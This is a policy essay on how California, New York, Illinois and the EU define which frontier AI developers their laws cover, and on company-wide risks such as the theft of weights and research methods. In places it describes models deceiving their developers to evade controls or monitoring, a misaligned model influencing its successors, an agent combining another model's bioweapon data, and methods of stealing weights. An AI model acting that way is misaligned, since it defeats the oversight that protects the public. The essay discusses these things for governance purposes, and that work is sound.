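# Company-wide risks in frontier AI development and the reach of laws triggered by models

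## How the first frontier AI laws decide what they cover

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, including those behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies train them, at great expense. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written laws specifically for those companies, mainly out of concern about weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The European Union covers the same companies through part of its much broader AI Act.

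Some frontier AI risks come from a particular model, such as one that might be able to help a novice make a pathogen. Company-wide risks arise from how a developer is run, secured or staffed, and no description of a single model would reveal them. A developer may guard its servers badly, employ someone who means harm, or give an untested model free access to the company's own systems. Its managers may also have no way to stop a project that worries them.

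Whether a law reaches company-wide risks depends on its trigger, which is the fact that brings a company or a model under the law, and its duties, which are what the company must then do. For example, a road-safety law might apply to any firm that owns a lorry above a certain weight. Its trigger is a fact about a lorry, but its duties might concern the firm, such as testing drivers for alcohol and keeping records of their hours. Similarly, the frontier AI laws are all triggered by a fact about a model, namely that somebody trains it with more than a set amount of computing power. The rival design, entity-based regulation, uses facts about the company instead. Legislators can combine a model trigger with duties that concern either the model or the company, so finding out how far each law goes requires reading its duties.

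### The threshold and the five texts

Legislators chose to measure models by the total number of additions and multiplications, or operations, used to train them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. All three state laws set their threshold at 10^26, and the EU sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25.

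The first attempt to use a threshold of 10^26 operations in a US state law failed. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than that amount of computation and more than $100 million to train. Critics thought a fixed threshold would become outdated, catching routine work while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Governor's Office (2024), he objected that the bill imposed "stringent standards" on any large system, even one doing simple work in a low-risk setting. Although this was an objection to the trigger, the bill he signed a year later kept the 10^26 figure and dropped only the cost test. The larger change was in the duties, which moved away from liability and towards transparency.

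That successor is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed on 29 September 2025. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Only the Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At signing, the California Governor's Office (2025) also highlighted the law's whistleblower protection and a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends updates.

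New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced the whole text in 2026 with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for in proportionate shares. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

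Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It has the same 72-hour deadline and the same $1 million and $3 million ceilings as New York's law. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the requirements for disclosure statements and the whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The requirements for a safety framework and a yearly independent audit follow on 1 January 2028. Neither of the other states requires such an audit. The firm regards the three statutes as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice,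 since developers will operate the same models in all three states and everywhere else.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk". The provider may contest this classification, and the European Commission may also apply it to a smaller model. Providers of such models must evaluate them, keep them secure, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in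 turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

### Definitions in the state laws

A *frontier model* is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the finished model qualifies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

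A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In California and New York, the definition also refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company is therefore covered from the first day of a training run intended to pass the threshold, months before the model exists. A firm that lightly tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered under this wording, because it has not itself used anywhere near 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition omits the phrase, so such a firm would find it slightly harder to show that it isn't covered there.

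A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This revenue test concerns the company, but it applies only to developers that already meet the computing test, and revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products and no rich parent company could train the world's most capable model and remain an ordinary frontier developer.

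That difference in size affects both a developer's duties and whether civil penalties apply to it. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large one must write a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks from internal use. In all three statutes, the civil penalties apply only to a large frontier developer that fails in its duties. A smaller laboratory that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but does not face a civil penalty under these statutes.

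To *deploy* a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either, so a developer never has to produce a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company.

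*Catastrophic risk* has the longest definition, and it contains a wide half and a narrow half. The wide half covers a foreseeable and material risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which takes in nearly everything a company does with one. The risk must be of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Then comes the narrow half. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

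- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A failing inside the company counts only if it can lead to a model doing something on that list. Stolen weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run it) fit the definition if the thief might use them to build a weapon. The theft of an unpublished training method fits much less easily because the method is not a model, so a court would have to trace the harm through whatever frontier model the thief later trained. A fall in a company's share price does not qualify as property damage. The statutes also exclude risks from information already public in a similar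 form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

A *critical safety incident*, the event that sets the reporting clock running, is one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
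3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after harm has happened. If a rival state copied all of a company's model weights, the company would have nothing to report under these clauses unless somebody was hurt. Only the deception clause can require a report before harm occurs. California's whistleblower chapter uses a somewhat wider definition, in which the first kind also includes damage to property and all four kinds apply to any foundation model, whether or not it passes the 10^26 threshold.

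### The framework and who writes it

The main duty on a large frontier developer is to have a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out its technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53 lists ten subjects, and the other two states copied the list almost unchanged. The sorting in the right-hand column is a judgement, since the statutes don't divide the subjects this way.

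| | What the framework must describe | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the developer draws on national and international standards and industry best practice | the company |
| 2 | The thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | a model |
| 3 | The mitigations that follow from those assessments | a model |
| 4 | The review of assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | a model |
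| 5 | The use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | a model |
| 6 | When and how the developer revises the framework | the company |
| 7 | Cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | the company |
| 8 | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | the company |
| 9 | Internal governance to make sure these processes happen | the company |
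| 10 | How the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | the company |

Six of the ten items concern the company, which is more than one would expect from a law triggered by models. Items one and six are mostly about maintaining the document. The other four are substantive but tied to models or to other items on the list. Item seven covers security only for unreleased weights, and item nine covers governance only as it relates to carrying out the framework. Items four and ten concern both models and the company, because deciding to use a model heavily in-house is a decision about that model and about how to run the company.

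The developer has almost complete discretion over what its framework says under each heading. The statute requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and failing to comply with it is one of the violations that carry a penalty. If a company's framework requires two senior people to approve any copying of model weights and one person acts alone, the Attorney General has grounds to seek a penalty. If the company had promised only to restrict access as appropriate, the same conduct would probably not be a violation.

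Developers have an obvious incentive to promise little in their frameworks, but some features of the laws counter it. Publishing a framework that omits any of the ten required subjects is itself a violation. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that California and Illinois left out. Publication also lets journalists, customers and competitors compare companies' frameworks. But a developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and it may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the original or revised framework.

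Defenders of the design see this freedom as its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that rules written too early may lock in methods that do not work, while rules written too late leave the public exposed. In its account, SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and requires them to produce evidence that government can check and later legislators can use. Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks in the three enacted laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. These are good reasons to begin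 with disclosure, but the resulting obligations are still only as firm as each company chooses to make them.

### Changes since the summer of 2026

By 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A threshold based on a count of operations meets the first criterion fairly well. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how hard it is to set any threshold, since too broad a definition burdens relatively harmless models. Any change to the number would require a new statute, because the Department can only make recommendations.

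California also enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They set criteria for independent verification bodies and, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, require a state registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. They concern who may carry out an audit and do not change which developers a law covers.

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, had not happened by early December 2026. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts in Congress before March 2026, when the White House published a policy framework calling for a light federal standard in place of state rules. The framework followed an executive order of December 2025. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan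 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). KPMG (2026) warned in August that the order or the framework might still lead to challenges against the state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, since that takes federal legislation, a valid regulation under it, or a court ruling.

The state legislators prepared for federal regulation. In California and New York, a developer may meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois lets developers meet all of its act's requirements this way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

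California may go further on its own. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The baseline standards would depart most from SB 53, because the state would set some of the rules that each company now writes for itself.

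## Why some risks belong to the company and not to a model

California uses a model to determine which developers must write a safety framework, yet most of what the framework covers concerns the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-developed argument for dropping the model trigger. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025, less than three months before California enacted SB 53, so the paper's main example of a model-based law is the vetoed SB 1047. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who had by then joined the White House science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They want frontier AI laws to apply to large developers as such, with duties that address all of a developer's risky activities, including how it handles models.

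### Dangers outside any single model

The argument starts with failures that don't depend on any property of a model. A developer might guard an unpublished training method so badly that a foreign rival steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone without proper vetting who then sabotages its safety systems. Or its managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. An inspector could test every model the company owns and find nothing wrong, because the faults lie in its security, hiring and management. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could regulate dangerous algorithms directly, since legislators would have to describe them in advance, and a good description might help the thieves.

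Other dangers arise when models work together. Developers increasingly have many AI agents split a task and work on the parts in parallel. The agents can be small, cheap models that each took far less than 10^26 operations to train, and the paper finds no reason to assume that hundreds of them together are safer than one large model. Small models had already become surprisingly strong by then. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. Such models also improve when given more computing power to think about each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds still did not address this run-time computing.

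The risk a model poses also depends on its surroundings. If a developer uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, the damage the model could do depends partly on the trading systems it can reach, the strategies the staff have chosen and the smaller models that work alongside it.

The paper's most useful example involves a developer with two models. The developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent, built or modified so that it contains no dangerous, non-public data about making biological threats. The other model is much weaker but contains some of this data. If an evaluator tests them separately, the agent can plan and carry out long projects but lacks the crucial facts, and the weaker model can't do much with the facts it has. If the agent can send questions to the weaker model, it can combine the data with its skill at planning and solving problems. Whether the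 agent can reach the weaker model depends on access permissions, how the developer separates its systems and whether anyone monitors the traffic.

Testing could reveal this danger if the evaluator gave the agent access to the weaker model. But the evaluator would have to know that both models exist and that they might interact. A report on either model alone would not provide that information, but a required assessment of all the company's models and the connections between them would.

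Failures can also spread from one part of a company to the rest. A misaligned model, whose aims differ from its developer's, might help train its successors or monitor the company's network. An insider who took control of model testing could hide faults in every model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides the sources of catastrophic risk into the model's behaviour, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance processes that authorise and constrain its use. This scheme is meant for organising audits, so it supports the distinction between company and model risks but does not show where most of the risk lies.

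### Banks, drugs and a $1 billion trigger

US law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, whereas drug companies mostly face rules that attach to each drug. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference between banks and drug companies to how their risks change over time. Nothing a drug company does later can normally make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI resembles banking because the developer of a widely used system has to defend it continually against new attacks, such as prompts that defeat its safeguards or malicious text planted in its training data.

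The comparison works best for models that developers run on their own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without the developer, and the model becomes more like the pill. Drug law is also less focused on products than the contrast suggests. The Food and Drug Administration inspects factories as well as approving drugs, so a rule that starts from a product can still reach into the company that makes it.

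The paper suggests using a spending test to decide which companies to cover. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to develop models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at or above the typical human level. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count spending on computing power alone, or combine the two measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. They expect the nature of these companies to change more slowly than that of their models, and they expect generalist legislators to find the companies easier to follow.

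Spending is also easier to count than computing power in some respects. To apply a compute threshold, a regulator must decide whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a failed run that the developer restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when its training ends. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't expressly address these cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that companies already track research spending for budgets and tax. The hard part of a spending test would be deciding which research it covers. A firm near the line could argue that some of its budget went to robotics or drug discovery, and a regulator would have to judge the purpose of the work.

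Regulators can also avoid deciding what counts as a new model if the law places duties on companies, which it can do whatever its trigger. A rule that requires disclosures for each new model has to specify how much fine-tuning, or how much new surrounding software, turns an old model into a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, and report major decisions in between. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models, because near-identical variants of one base model would create redundant paperwork.

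Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes fairly close to the proposal. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover a company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and had at least one model that cost it $5 million. The bill therefore keeps one test based on a model, and its threshold for company spending is a tenth of the one in the Carnegie paper.

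### A model trigger with company duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law can combine a model trigger with duties for the whole company. Such a law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and regulate that developer's governance or its defences against hostile insiders. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would still have some of the difficulties of counting computing power.

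Those difficulties shrink when one model is enough to bring the whole company under the law. A dispute about failed runs or synthetic data then matters only for a company that has no model clearly above the threshold. SB 53's definition also has no time limit, so a developer that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer between projects.

A law triggered by a model can still address company-wide risks. Once a company starts a training run above the threshold, a legislature could require it to vet its staff, protect its research methods or keep an independent safety committee. The paper argues that model-based requirements are, by their nature, unable to address some of these risks, but that argument is about the duties a law imposes, not what triggers them. For example, a rule on how to test models won't stop the theft of an algorithm.

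The drafting history of SB 53 supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists what legislators cut to satisfy its opponents. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Risk assessments for internal models would no longer be public, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The trigger would have worked just as well with the stronger duties, and Illinois later combined the same threshold with a yearly audit.

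Two other cuts did affect coverage. Legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The two-model example tests the final wording well. Assume that the agent took more than 10^26 operations to train, that the weaker model did not, and that the company is a large frontier developer. Its framework only has to cover its frontier models, so it can leave out the weaker one. The act also defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model, so the cybersecurity item does not cover the weaker model's weights. Yet the danger from the pair probably counts as catastrophic risk if the agent could give expert-level help with a weapon. The exclusion for harm involving other software would not apply, because the agent would have contributed materially to the harm.

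The company would then have to describe how it manages that risk when it uses the agent internally. But it has no express duty to test the two models together, and it could write its capability thresholds for the agent alone. A legislature could close this gap by extending the framework to every model the company holds, without changing the trigger.

### Two companies under SB 53

The table applies the full text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, to two hypothetical companies. The first is a laboratory with $40 million in yearly revenue, no rich affiliates and plenty of investors' money. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. The second is a technology company with $50 billion in revenue that has trained ten models, each with 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

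| Provision | The laboratory | The giant |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report | Not while the model stays in-house | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Refrain from punishing risk staff who report dangers | Yes | No |
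| Give those staff an anonymous internal channel | No | No |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | No |

The laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must normally report incidents within 15 days, and it must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it later sold access to a customer, it would have to provide a transparency report containing little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments.

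The laboratory would owe no civil penalty for concealing an incident, because the penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to "a large frontier developer". Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives the same wording in the codified version. The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce against a small company than the penalty section. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents could report the concealment to the Attorney General and sue if the laboratory retaliated, and the court could grant an injunction and award legal fees. Even after the report, the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under the act for the concealment, though other laws would still apply.

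This gap comes from the revenue threshold, and revenue is a fact about the company. A spending test would work better only if its threshold were low enough. Bullock and colleagues' *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) put the cost of training with more than 10^26 operations at over $100 million at the time, and noted that computing power has historically become much cheaper. The laboratory might therefore need only a few hundred million dollars a year. It would then have no duties under a $1 billion test, whereas SB 53 at least requires it to report incidents. Michigan's $100 million threshold would probably cover the laboratory.

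California may reconsider its definition of a large frontier developer. The yearly review must assess whether the definition covers "well-resourced frontier developers", a term that in its ordinary sense includes a laboratory with large investments and few customers. The California Department of Technology invited public comments until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The act does not cover the giant company, whatever its revenue, because the company has never trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Its ten models took 9.5 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single model exceeds the threshold. The act encourages only frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The company's staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law, and dangerous conduct at the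 company might not break any law.

However, another 6 × 10^24 operations of tuning would take one of the giant's models to 1.01 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, and bring the company under SB 53. Staying below the threshold may also become harder for any company that wants to compete. The first model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one through distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. If the giant distilled another company's model, SB 53 does not clearly count the computing power used to train the original toward the giant's total.

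Here the gap follows from the trigger, but a different model trigger could narrow it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would also have covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators later replaced that performance test with the cost floor, as Bullock and colleagues record. New York's act covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments removed them. The EU's lower threshold would cover the giant, because each of the company's models took more than nine times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

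### Objections to a company trigger

Some of the most detailed criticism of company triggers predates the Carnegie paper, so it addresses the general idea and not the $1 billion proposal. One worry is that developers would evade the law by splitting their research among several companies that each spend too little to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long had ways to deal with such schemes. Courts can look behind a company to its owners, merge the assets of related companies in bankruptcy, or treat linked firms as one employer. Banking regulators examine which companies control others. With so few plausible frontier developers, an artificial split would also be obvious. Their sample text has no rule on affiliates, but legislators could borrow the one in SB 53, which adds up the revenue of all companies under common control.

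Developers may also try to evade model triggers. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in 2023, compared compute thresholds with the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, nevertheless consider training compute hard to circumvent, because it still contributes so much to what a model can do. A developer that used less compute would usually get a weaker model, but it could under-report its compute without weakening the model.

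The harder problem is that small companies can build dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared three weeks before the Carnegie paper, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for this reason. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves look small by measures such as head count. This argument is persuasive against thresholds based on head count but less persuasive against those based on AI spending. Still, a $1 billion spending threshold would miss any company that reached dangerous capabilities for less.

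Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness, but reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need a law of their own. They concede that they have no very good answer to risks from systems behind the frontier. They favour making critical infrastructure more resilient, and doubt that limits on who may possess or use powerful models would work without close international coordination. SB 53 has a similar weakness. According to its legislative findings, models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risk, and California may then need further legislation.

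A company trigger might also burden the wrong large firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against covering established companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The $1 billion test mostly avoids this because it counts only spending on developing general-purpose models, so a bank that buys a chatbot for all its staff would not qualify. The test would still burden a company that spends heavily and builds mediocre models. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the focus on big spenders as an advantage because it spares start-ups and directs scarce government expertise to the frontier. How much the burden matters depends on what the law requires. Disclosure would cost little next to a $1 billion research budget, but a licensing system like the one for nuclear plants might cost a great deal.

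Defenders of model triggers argue that these track risk better than company triggers do. Arnold and Bernardo attribute the distinctive problems of foundation models to the models themselves rather than to their creators, who vary considerably. They recommend combining a compute threshold with capability tests. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring regulation. That incentive would be weaker if outsiders did the testing, or if capabilities were only an additional trigger in a law that already covered the company. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk,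 and others would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

Arnold and Bernardo's argument is strongest for dangers such as a model's ability to help with a weapon. It is weaker for a company's poor security, which can be equally bad whatever its models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing thresholds that match the purpose of a law. For company-wide risks, that principle favours a threshold based on some feature of the company, although the report expresses doubts about the usual company-level measures.

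Another option is to regulate what people do with AI, which leaves developers freer to experiment. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to a later post by Ball, criticizes the debate for treating AI as a single object rather than a layered system, and raises the question of where in that system each risk arises. Some risks plainly arise from use. But if a model acquires a tendency to deceive in training, a user can't easily detect or correct it, and may be the one deceived.

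Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on developers. Their example is Texas's House Bill 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. On their reading, a small business might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media. The bill addressed discrimination, so its breadth is weak evidence against a narrow rule on, say, cyberattacks. But even a well-drafted rule on use would come too late for many company-wide risks, because a thief can steal a research method, or an employee can sabotage a safety system, before the company has a product for anyone to use.

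## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A frontier developer usually protects all its models with the same systems. Its staff sign in through one set of accounts, train models on a few large computing clusters, and rely on the same cloud providers, software packages and contractors. A thief who breaks into these systems may therefore reach every model the company owns, including unfinished ones, along with its training code and research notes.

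*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, describes two breaches. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model meant for a limited set of users, through access Anthropic had given a contractor.

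Companies can limit the damage from a breach by dividing their networks and guarding their most capable models more closely. But thieves can choose the easiest copy to steal, such as a backup or a version engineers keep for testing, so protecting one copy well may achieve little.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that hasn't been updated. Others include bribing employees, getting an agent hired, compromising a supplier and breaking into a building with weapons. The researchers found real-world uses of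 the vast majority. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The study then divided attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level is the protection a company would need against the matching class.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
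| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Experts also scored each method's chance of success in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for crime groups and weaker attackers but feasible for states. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The experts agreed much less about states' chances of success than about those of weaker attackers. RAND warned that its estimates might be too low, because most state operations never become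 public.

Since then, most public information about companies' security has come from the companies themselves. The evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that twelve companies' policies cover weight security. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. That would put it at roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection at about levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, with level 4 for models that can carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. These recommendations are targets and don't show what level the company has reached.

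In the April 2026 incident, the intruders reportedly gained use of a model but not a copy of its weights. A company can protect its weights well and still lose control over who uses the model. The incident doesn't disprove Anthropic's description, but it shows why an outsider would want more than a company's own word.

### Research secrets are harder to protect

RAND's 2024 study did not cover the theft of research methods, but a second RAND team did in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to clean training data, a recipe for reinforcement learning, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

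A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so a security team can watch for unusually large transfers and limit how the files can be read. A valuable research method, however, may fit into a few sentences. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with it, and an engineer could accidentally reveal it in casual conversation. The researchers identified 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could easily exploit people and poor internal processes.

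A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without paying to train a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND's 2024 study put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Stolen methods are worth little without the chips, data and skilled engineers needed to build a model. But a rival that has these can use the methods in every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single model.

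By their figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years of progress at that rate is three halvings, which cuts the requirement to about an eighth. A company that stole two years' worth of methods could then match a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations with about 5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold in the state laws. The real saving could be much smaller, because methods do not always transfer well and a competent rival would have discovered some of them anyway.

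The team also defined five security levels for research methods, and thought that many developers might already have most of the protections in the lowest two. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. The main principle is to limit how many people know the whole of a valuable method.

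### What the state laws ask about security

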